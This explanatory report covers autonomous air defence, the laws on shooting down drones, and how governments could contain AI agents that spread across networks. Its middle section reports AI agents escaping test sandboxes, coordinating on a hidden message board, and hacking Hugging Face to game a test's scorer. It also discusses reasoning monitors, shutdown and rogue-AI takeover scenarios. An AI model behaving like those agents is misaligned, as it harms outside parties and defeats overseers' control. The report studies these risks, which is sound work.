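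Supervision may also be weaker in practice than on paper. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems once in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). To speed up approvals, a September Pentagon memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons.

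### Phalanx and the older automatic guns

For decades, navies have had guns that can fire by themselves. The US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, in 1980. It is meant to shoot down missiles that have got past all the ship's other defences.

In automatic mode, Phalanx's search radar picks up an object and the computer works out its speed and course. If the object's approach matches the settings for a threat, a second radar tracks it and the gun opens fire. The radar follows the bullets as well as the target, so the computer can correct the aim. When the target no longer looks like a threat, the gun stops and searches for another. The crew can also set Phalanx to track the target but wait for permission to fire.

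A sailor watching Phalanx in automatic mode can stop it, but probably not in time to prevent a mistake. Newer versions fire 75 rounds a second, so if the sailor takes two seconds to react, the gun has fired 150 rounds. As with the South African gun at Lohatla, the useful decisions come before the firing starts. The Phalanx crew has to check what else is nearby and decide when to turn on automatic mode.

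The Phalanx gun can work as its designers intended. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used it to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

The Phalanx, a shipboard gun that can fire automatically, has hit friendly forces. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett locked on to the cloud and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 bomber that was towing a practice target. The two airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range, so a human decision did not prevent the accident.

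### The Patriot deaths of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border as it returned from a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died. Patriot's computer classifies objects partly by how they fly, and a British board of inquiry found that it had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

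The crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

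According to the board, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, but had given this crew little training in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been the wrong choice against a real missile.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command's investigation concluded that the system had identified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, later wrote that an officer had ordered the launchers only to "ready", but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

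The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It credited the system with defeating Iraqi ballistic missiles in all nine engagements, so the same automation probably saved lives. But the panel found that the transponder queries had performed poorly and that batteries knew too little about other aircraft in the area. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

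The radars of some 60 Patriot batteries in the region may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the software misclassified an aircraft only once in a million observations, a few million observations would produce a few mistakes. The panel recommended better identification of friendly aircraft, a shared picture of the airspace, and more operator involvement and control.

Giving operators more control helps only if they have information the software lacks. The Patriot soldiers approved the shot at the Tornado themselves, but they relied on the computer's classification and a query that had failed. A second source, such as a radar controller who knew a Tornado was returning, would have given them a reason to hold fire.

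### Are weapons aimed only at machines harmless?

Supporters of automatic air defence argue that it attacks objects and protects people. That is a strong argument for letting a ship's gun fire at a missile, but the Patriot deaths show its weakness, because the software had classified both aircraft as missiles. A rule against targeting people doesn't protect a pilot whose aircraft has been mistaken for a missile. Neither does the word "materiel" in the American directive, since an aircraft is equipment whether or not anyone is inside.

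The risk of confusion may be higher with drones than it was with missiles. A Shahed flies at around 180 kilometres per hour, much like a helicopter or a light aircraft, so speed alone can't distinguish them. Ukraine also sends helicopters and propeller aircraft to hunt Shaheds, which means flying close to them. An interceptor's camera may help, but less so at night or in cloud.

Falling wreckage can injure people on the ground even when the software identifies the target correctly. Programmers can set areas and heights where a weapon must not fire, but they can't easily program it to judge whether a stray drone is armed, and most people can't easily judge that either.

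Human decisions have a poor record too. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. A better comparison is therefore between the error rate of software alone and that of tired people using software, but neither rate seems to be public for drone interceptors.

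Automatic fire is easiest to justify on a ship at sea under missile attack, because there are few bystanders and a person would react too slowly. A base can come close to those conditions if it keeps friendly aircraft well away and turns on the automatic mode only during an attack. Over a city, a person should normally approve each target or formation and let the software finish the chase. An exception might make sense for jets heading for a power station if the defenders have cleared their own aircraft from the sky. In peacetime, nearly every unknown drone is harmless, and waiting a few seconds for a human decision rarely leads to deaths.

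### Positions, and the talks in Geneva

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. Those still allowed could attack only objects that are military by nature, with limits on where and for how long they operate. A person would have to be able to supervise them and step in, and they could be used only where no civilians are present. A ship's gun at sea would meet that last condition, but an automatic interceptor over Kyiv would not, even though it is there to protect civilians.

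Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). It would restrict other autonomous systems. Its proposal could therefore allow a well-supervised interceptor.

Critics think American policy is too permissive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks it describes. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. How strict the policy is depends largely on its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate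 because the right level varies with the situation. The vagueness is reasonable for weapons as different as Phalanx and a hunting drone, but it makes violations hard to prove.

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

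The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia also raised procedural objections that forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) listed Ukraine among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one. Few countries need automatic defences more than Ukraine, so it presumably expects that a treaty could allow them.

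The conference settled on a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called the compromise a missed opportunity.

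Supporters of a treaty could also turn to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations. A treaty reached that way would avoid a Russian or American veto, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Even without a treaty, the laws of war apply to automatic weapons, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions against harming civilians.

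## How can AI agents that spread over networks be contained, and who in government decides?

To stop an AI agent loose on a computer network, someone has to shut down or disconnect the computers it runs on. In the best-documented case so far, the company that had built the agents did this, but it took more than a week to realise that the attacking agents were its own.

### The Hugging Face incident

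In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then, without any person ordering it, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that ran with fewer safeguards than its public products.

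The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Many agents soon had the answer they needed, but they had read that the scorer also checked how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to fool the check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

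METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents read the board, described the hacking as unethical in their written reasoning and took no part. Another hesitated, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" without the authority to do so.

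| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI's security staff repair a system that the agents had overloaded, which also wipes the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | Agents start running code on Hugging Face's servers |
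| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The repair in early July shows that removing one route does little if the same agents keep running with the same reasons to look for another. The staff in charge, who didn't know about the message board, removed the agents' access and restarted the tests. The agents were back within days.

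### Who stopped the agents

Companies handled the containment. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The security firm CrowdStrike advised it. Hugging Face had been defending itself without knowing who was attacking. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they were already cancelled. By contrast, when the US Navy lost control of a Fire Scout helicopter in 2010, it could immediately tell everyone whose aircraft it was.

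The evidence about the agents' behaviour is better than the evidence about the response. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, saw about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of its own investigation, so the account of how the incident ended comes mostly from OpenAI. The company does admit failures it could have played down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that it missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

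This case was also fairly easy to end because, as far as is known, the main model kept running on OpenAI's own computers, where OpenAI could stop it by stopping the tests. If the agents had copied the model's weights to computers elsewhere, stopping the tests would not have been enough.

### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI has since connected its monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, to alarms that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff should manually pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI describes fully automatic shutdown as an "end goal", and in a letter to two members of Congress it said its engineers were developing it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

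Thirty minutes would have been fast enough in July, because hundreds of agents took hours to pick up the method that one of them had found for getting data out of Hugging Face. The long delay was in noticing the agents' activity. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all tests and reinforcement-learning runs in which its more capable models use tools, and it calculates that the current system would have paged its staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from this incident, and the next agents may do something that the monitor doesn't detect.

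How much to automate shutdown depends on what the model is doing when the alarm goes off. A false alarm during a test wastes a few hours of computing. If the model is helping to run a hospital or a power grid, a false alarm could hurt people, so the operator would need a backup system ready before letting software shut it down.

### From revoking access to cutting networks

The mildest measure is to revoke access. The company that runs a model can suspend an account, slow the model down or stop it, and people whose passwords were stolen can cancel them. This works as long as the agent depends on an account or a computer that somebody responsible controls. It doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because each user runs a separate copy that the developer can't switch off. OpenAI expects such open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

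If nobody can find the right account, the operator can isolate the data centre by disconnecting it from outside networks. The operator must disconnect every link, including the ones its own engineers use for maintenance. Leaving the power on at first lets investigators study the agents while they are running. But a large data centre serves many customers, and disconnecting it takes all of them offline.

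The next step is to shut down the connected machines that an agent might use to hurt people, such as driverless cars, delivery drones, factory robots and water pumps. This would not stop the AI itself, which would keep running elsewhere. Stopping a single car by remote command is fairly simple if its software is sound, but stopping the right 50,000 machines across a country is much harder. Officials would need to know which models share the weakness, where they are and which companies, many of them abroad, can reach them remotely. They would also need to know what each machine is for, because a pump that an attacker could misuse may be supplying a hospital.

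Cutting networks is the most drastic of the ordinary measures. Egypt's government did this in 2011, taking most of the country offline for about five days. A national shutdown keeps agents inside the country from reaching those outside, but copies on both sides keep running. It also cuts off payments, emergency calls that travel over the internet and most of the people trying to solve the problem.

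A little arithmetic explains why these measures have to be thorough. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent are running and their number doubles each day. If responders remove a share *r* of the copies each day before the rest double, the number changes every day by a factor of:

2 × (1 − *r*)

If 1,000 copies of an agent double every day and defenders remove a fraction *r* of them daily, the number of copies falls only if *r* is more than a half. Removing 40 per cent a day leaves about 6,200 copies after ten days, while removing 60 per cent leaves about 107. A single strike that destroys 99 per cent of the copies leaves 10, which grow to 1,280 within a week if no more are removed. As far as is known, the July agents did not multiply like this, and a large model needs scarce, expensive chips, which would slow the doubling. But anyone who proposes a single strike against a widespread AI still has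 to explain how the remaining copies would be dealt with.

### Three extreme options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered what the United States could do if ordinary measures had failed. He assumed that the AI was spreading worldwide and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government. He looked only at options that the country could carry out alone, quickly and everywhere. He therefore excluded cutting the power to individual data centres, though he thinks this would probably matter in practice, and missile strikes on them, which would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

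**The first option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons.** A warhead that explodes high above the ground sends radiation into the upper atmosphere, which produces a very strong, very short burst of radio energy. The burst creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would create 500 volts across a one-centimetre piece of metal, and more across longer wires. Even 500 volts can destroy small electronic parts.

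Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows reduces it to about a tenth, so the same centimetre of metal would pick up 50 volts. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, and the computers that matter most would be inside large, solid buildings. Vermeer doubts that anyone could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

The pulse from each warhead could reach more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover.

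The pulse could badly damage power grids even if it spared the computers. That might eventually cut off the AI's electricity, but data centres have backup generators and most homes don't, so people would lose the power and communications they needed to fight any remaining AI. The pulse would also look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer therefore concludes that the option would probably be very unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

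**The second is to shut down the internet worldwide.** There are three ways to try. One is to corrupt or withdraw the announcements that networks constantly exchange about which addresses they can reach, so that data no longer gets to its destination. Another is to disrupt the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, although a program that has stored those addresses doesn't need it. The third is to physically disconnect cables and exchanges.

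Thousands of organisations in nearly every country own parts of the internet, and its designers built it to route around breaks. Vermeer thinks an internet shutdown could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but is unlikely to be complete. A shutdown would also stop much of what modern societies depend on. An AI that had prepared for it could wait, and governments would come under great pressure to turn the internet back on.

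**The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one.** Vermeer discusses two kinds. "Digital vermin" would be simple programs that spread through networks and compete with the rogue AI for computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI's copies and attack them. This approach would be far more selective than a nuclear pulse, but it is speculative. The vermin would also take computing power from everyone else and might be as hard to remove as the rogue AI. A hunter/killer would have to break into other people's computers and keep running there without close supervision, which would make it quite similar to a rogue AI.

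Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and many of his figures are rough, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on them. The risk of nuclear war would be just as serious if 75 warheads were enough instead of 150. All three options make sense only if people could not otherwise regain control. If recovery were possible but very expensive, for instance because a country had to replace millions of computers over several years, wrecking the power grid would probably make things worse. During the first days of a crisis, officials would struggle to tell whether they could regain control another way.

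### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also watched officials attempt such decisions in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who advise the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

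In the first turn, a fictional cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading around the world and had started taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

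The participants' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response to the second.

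They did identify some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines and found that the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines in case the software was compromised. Two groups worried that putting these switches in so many products could create security and civil rights problems.

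They also lacked a response plan and rules of engagement, the standing orders on when and how a military may use force. Existing rules assume the enemy includes people, and don't help an officer decide whether a military cyber unit may delete an agent from a hospital's server, or from a server in a friendly country that hasn't given permission. Every group wanted to counterattack in the second turn, but nobody knew how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

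In two runs, participants discussed the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover. Participants in another discussion pointed out that an AI this widespread would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks, so the government might have no trustworthy way to reach the public.

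An exercise like this is good at showing which tools people want but don't have. Four groups of different people independently looked for a way to shut down selected machines, which is decent evidence that no ready one existed in 2025. The split over attribution is also convincing, because it follows from the options themselves rather than the participants' personalities.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, since RAND's staff wrote it into the scenario, or whether any measure would work. For instance, participants wanted rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, but nobody had to demonstrate that this is possible. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts, and one of the four groups included only one official. People also behave differently in a two-hour exercise than in a crisis with real deaths. RAND planned to run the scenario again with more carefully prepared options,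 including versions in which participants can quickly find out who is responsible. Comparing those runs with the first four would better show which capabilities matter.

### Who would decide in the United States

In practice the AI company decides first, as OpenAI did in July, although shutting down its own product loses it money and hurts its reputation. The government's role is much less clear. Somani and colleagues found that American law had no emergency threshold, and that still seems to be the case.

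On 4 October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). Its head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). The vice president and the treasury secretary will also take part (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

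The force coordinates and advises, despite its military-sounding name. Its published tasks don't give Clayton the power to order a company to switch off a model. The force will review how federal agencies find out about AI break-ins and failures, and suggest how the government could respond better, including by using powers it already has. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

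Clayton has been willing to give instructions anyway. Agents from Anthropic, another AI company, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had "immediately" told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He is considering compulsory incident reports and holds companies responsible for what their agents do. A request like this works with a large American company that wants the government's goodwill, but a foreign company, or one that disputes the facts, might refuse.

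The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could order proportionate measures, up to a full shutdown, through the federal cybersecurity agency. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also go to court. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

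Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, argues that the government now has no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The bill would also set a threshold, covering unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, as well as sabotage of a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, and loss of control.

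The bill fits the July incident badly. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI could have argued that the law didn't apply, though the government could have answered that the test was no longer controlled once the agents got out. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the drafters could hardly have had this case in mind. Congress should narrow the exclusion to tests that stay within their limits. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is too long for an attack that did its worst damage in three days.

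The bill would apply only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. It could not help much with a stolen copy or an open model on a criminal's server, because no cooperative company would receive the order. In those cases, the president and the National Security Council would decide what to do, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies would carry it out. Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the president wartime powers over communications, but its provision on wired networks requires a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether an AI with no country behind it could count as that threat.

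### China and the incident channel

Participants in all four RAND runs wanted a private line to Beijing about rogue AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China confirmed it the next day. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

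VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* includes interviews with experts about when the channel might be used. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Australia said this had already happened there, when an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the US and China to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

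Triolo also pointed out that each government must first get its own companies to report incidents. OpenAI didn't know for nine days that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the US government could not have warned anyone during that time. Even a company that knew about an attack might hesitate to tell the US government if officials would then share the details with China.

China added AI safety to its national emergency response plan in 2025, alongside older dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This gives officials a reason to prepare, but it doesn't specify who may disconnect a data centre or when the Chinese government would notify the US government.

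The channel would be most valuable in the situation that divided RAND's participants. If an agent that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory carried out an attack, an early admission from China could stop the United States from treating it as an act of war. But a government that had attacked on purpose would have strong reason to send the same message. The Americans would need some proof, such as records of the agent's activity or access to the model, which is the kind of information each side guards most closely. The two governments planned their next talks for November, around a summit in Shenzhen. Sisson expected no major breakthrough there but thought that even a modest agreement could be built on.

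## Does it matter, in law and in morality, that nobody is aboard?

"Lethal force against an autonomous target" is an odd phrase, because a drone isn't alive. Shooting one down destroys property. The force is lethal only if it reaches a person, such as a passenger, a nearby operator, a passer-by or someone in a home hit by wreckage. Germany's constitutional judges relied on this difference in their 2006 ruling on hijacked aircraft.

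### Peacetime: force to protect life

In peacetime, police officers and the soldiers who help them act under human rights law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows potentially lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for one of a few purposes. The relevant one here is defending someone from unlawful violence. A drone has no right to life, so the article protects only the people around it. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 2 also covers force that kills someone unintentionally, as a missile fired at a drone over a housing estate could.

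In the McCann case, British soldiers had shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar, honestly believing that the three were about to set off a bomb. The court did not blame the soldiers for the mistake, but it found against the British government, which had planned the operation badly and made too little allowance for faulty intelligence. By the same reasoning, a crew that honestly mistakes a friendly drone for a hostile one may have done nothing unlawful, but a government that gave the crew no means of telling the two apart may be responsible for any deaths.

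Article 2 doesn't fit runaway machines well. A drone with a dying battery isn't committing "unlawful violence", so on a literal reading the police could never put a bystander at risk to stop it, even if it was about to fall on a school. A court would probably reject that reading, because governments also have a duty to protect people from dangers they know about.

For private citizens, the machine is mainly someone else's property. Froomkin and Colangelo (2015), in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, consider it obvious that people may use force against a robot that physically attacks them. Most of their article covers American law on drones that trespass or may be spying, where a person's fear can be reasonable even if it is mistaken. Froomkin told GE that a person in this position must compare the drone's value with the possible harm in a split second. He pointed out the odd result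 that people have less right to damage a drone if it looks expensive.

### War: the people below still count

In armed conflict, most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, in offence or defence and on any territory. A Ukrainian crew that fires at a Shahed over Kyiv is therefore carrying out an attack and must follow the rules on attacks.

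Under Article 52, the crew may attack only a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy attack drone easily meets both conditions, but a hobbyist's lost drone normally meets neither.

Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The precautions in Article 57 require the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and to give a warning if circumstances permit.

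Article 58 requires the side that expects to come under attack to keep military objectives away from densely populated areas, as far as feasible. An air-defence battery is a military objective, so parking one in the courtyard of a block of flats may draw fire onto the residents. But a battery too far away can't protect them, and the word "feasible" leaves commanders room to balance the two risks.

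The absence of a crew matters less in war than in peacetime, because soldiers may lawfully kill the pilot of an enemy bomber. It does remove a few protections, since a pilot can surrender and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids shooting at someone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. A drone's operator may still be a lawful target on the ground. The ICRC holds that drone operators have the same status and responsibilities as pilots of crewed aircraft, and that distance does not reduce their obligations.

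*The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* argues that a drone strike must comply with the law on the use of force between states, the law of armed conflict and human rights law. States owe their duties under the last two to individuals, so one state cannot consent to another's violation of them. The argument seems equally sound when a drone is the target. Poland could invite allied jets into its airspace, but it could not waive the rights of the people in the house at Wyryki.

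An AI acting for itself might not trigger the law of armed conflict. The parties to an armed conflict must be states or organised armed groups, and a group of AI agents is probably neither. If so, an army fighting them at home would have to follow the stricter peacetime rules, however much damage the agents had done.

### The ban on weapons against civil aircraft

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace because of a navigation error, killing all 269 people aboard. The following May, the member states of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, agreed to add Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. If they intercept one, they must not endanger the people on board or the safety of the aircraft.

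Kurtpınar and Scott (2024) report in *The legality of countering potential threats posed by drones* that the amendment had 156 parties by February 2024. They consider it customary law, which would also bind the remaining states. ICAO has since restated the ban, listing uncrewed aircraft among the technologies that endanger civil aviation.

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the article also protects a drone with nobody aboard. Kurtpınar and Scott think it does, citing an ICAO manual that applies the article to remotely piloted aircraft. The wording supports them, because the ban on weapons isn't limited to aircraft carrying people, and it mentions the safety of the aircraft separately from the lives on board.

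The article's history, however, suggests that it was meant to protect crewed aircraft. States adopted it because 269 people had died, and Kurtpınar and Scott acknowledge that its drafters had crewed aircraft in mind. Several countries, including the United States and Poland, have since passed laws that let officials destroy civilian drones, which suggests that they don't think the article forbids it. The convention as a whole also deals with international aviation, though Kurtpınar and Scott read this article as covering domestic flights. The ICAO manual also leaves a gap, because an aircraft that flies itself isn't remotely piloted.

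If the article covers drones, the choice of effector becomes a legal question. Kurtpınar and Scott define a weapon as something capable of causing death, damage or destruction. Missiles, lasers and high-power microwaves clearly qualify. Taking over the control link need not damage anything, so it is closer to making an airliner land, which the article allows. Jamming is harder to classify because a jammed drone may fly home or crash.

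The article preserves a state's right to self-defence under the UN Charter. Kurtpınar and Scott limit that right to an armed attack by another state, and conclude that most uses of weapons against civilian drones would be illegal. That seems too strict. If a criminal flew a drone carrying a grenade towards a football crowd, the police would have to let it arrive unless they could take control of it, because no state would be behind the attack. International law also recognises pleas of distress and necessity, which can excuse a breach in some emergencies. But Kurtpınar and Scott sensibly advise police to choose the method that does the least damage.

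The convention's general rules for civil aircraft do not cover military, customs and police aircraft. Article 3 bis therefore does not protect a Russian Shahed, nor did it protect the Norwegian military drone that fell at Wydrza. The convention also preserves the freedom of action of states at war, and the ICRC notes that experts debate how far civil aviation treaties apply in wartime.

Having nobody aboard may still matter when the intruder is military. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* compares the Russian drones over Poland in September 2025 with the Russian MiG-31 fighters that entered Estonian airspace the same month. It argues that Poland could treat the drones as an armed attack because it could not know whether they were armed, but that the crewed fighters' flight was not an armed attack. A better explanation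 for the difference is that a pilot can answer the radio, follow an escort and turn back, while an attack drone may have nobody who can be persuaded to turn it back. Uncertainty about weapons can't fully explain the difference, since a MiG-31 can carry missiles.

### Three cases

Suppose an unarmed drone has lost its link over a suburb in peacetime. Human rights law applies, so the police may put bystanders at risk only if the drone endangers lives. A light drone that will probably land safely hardly endangers anyone. The case for firing is stronger if the drone weighs several hundred kilograms and is losing height over a motorway, provided that its owner can't regain control and the police have no less forceful way to stop it. Article 3 bis may rule out a missile if the drone is civilian. The article doesn't apply to a foreign air force's drone, but the people underneath have the same right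 to life in either case.

An armed drone approaching a city in wartime is a military objective. Article 51 is difficult to apply because it weighs harm to civilians against *military* advantage, while the crew firing at the drone is mainly trying to save civilians. Read literally, the article might not count saving a hospital as an advantage. In practice, destroying an enemy weapon is itself a military advantage, and a commander can estimate the deaths with and without the shot, as in the rule for firing over people. Under Article 57, which is more demanding, a crew that could safely hit the drone over a reservoir but waits until it is above a block of flats has probably failed to take a feasible precaution.

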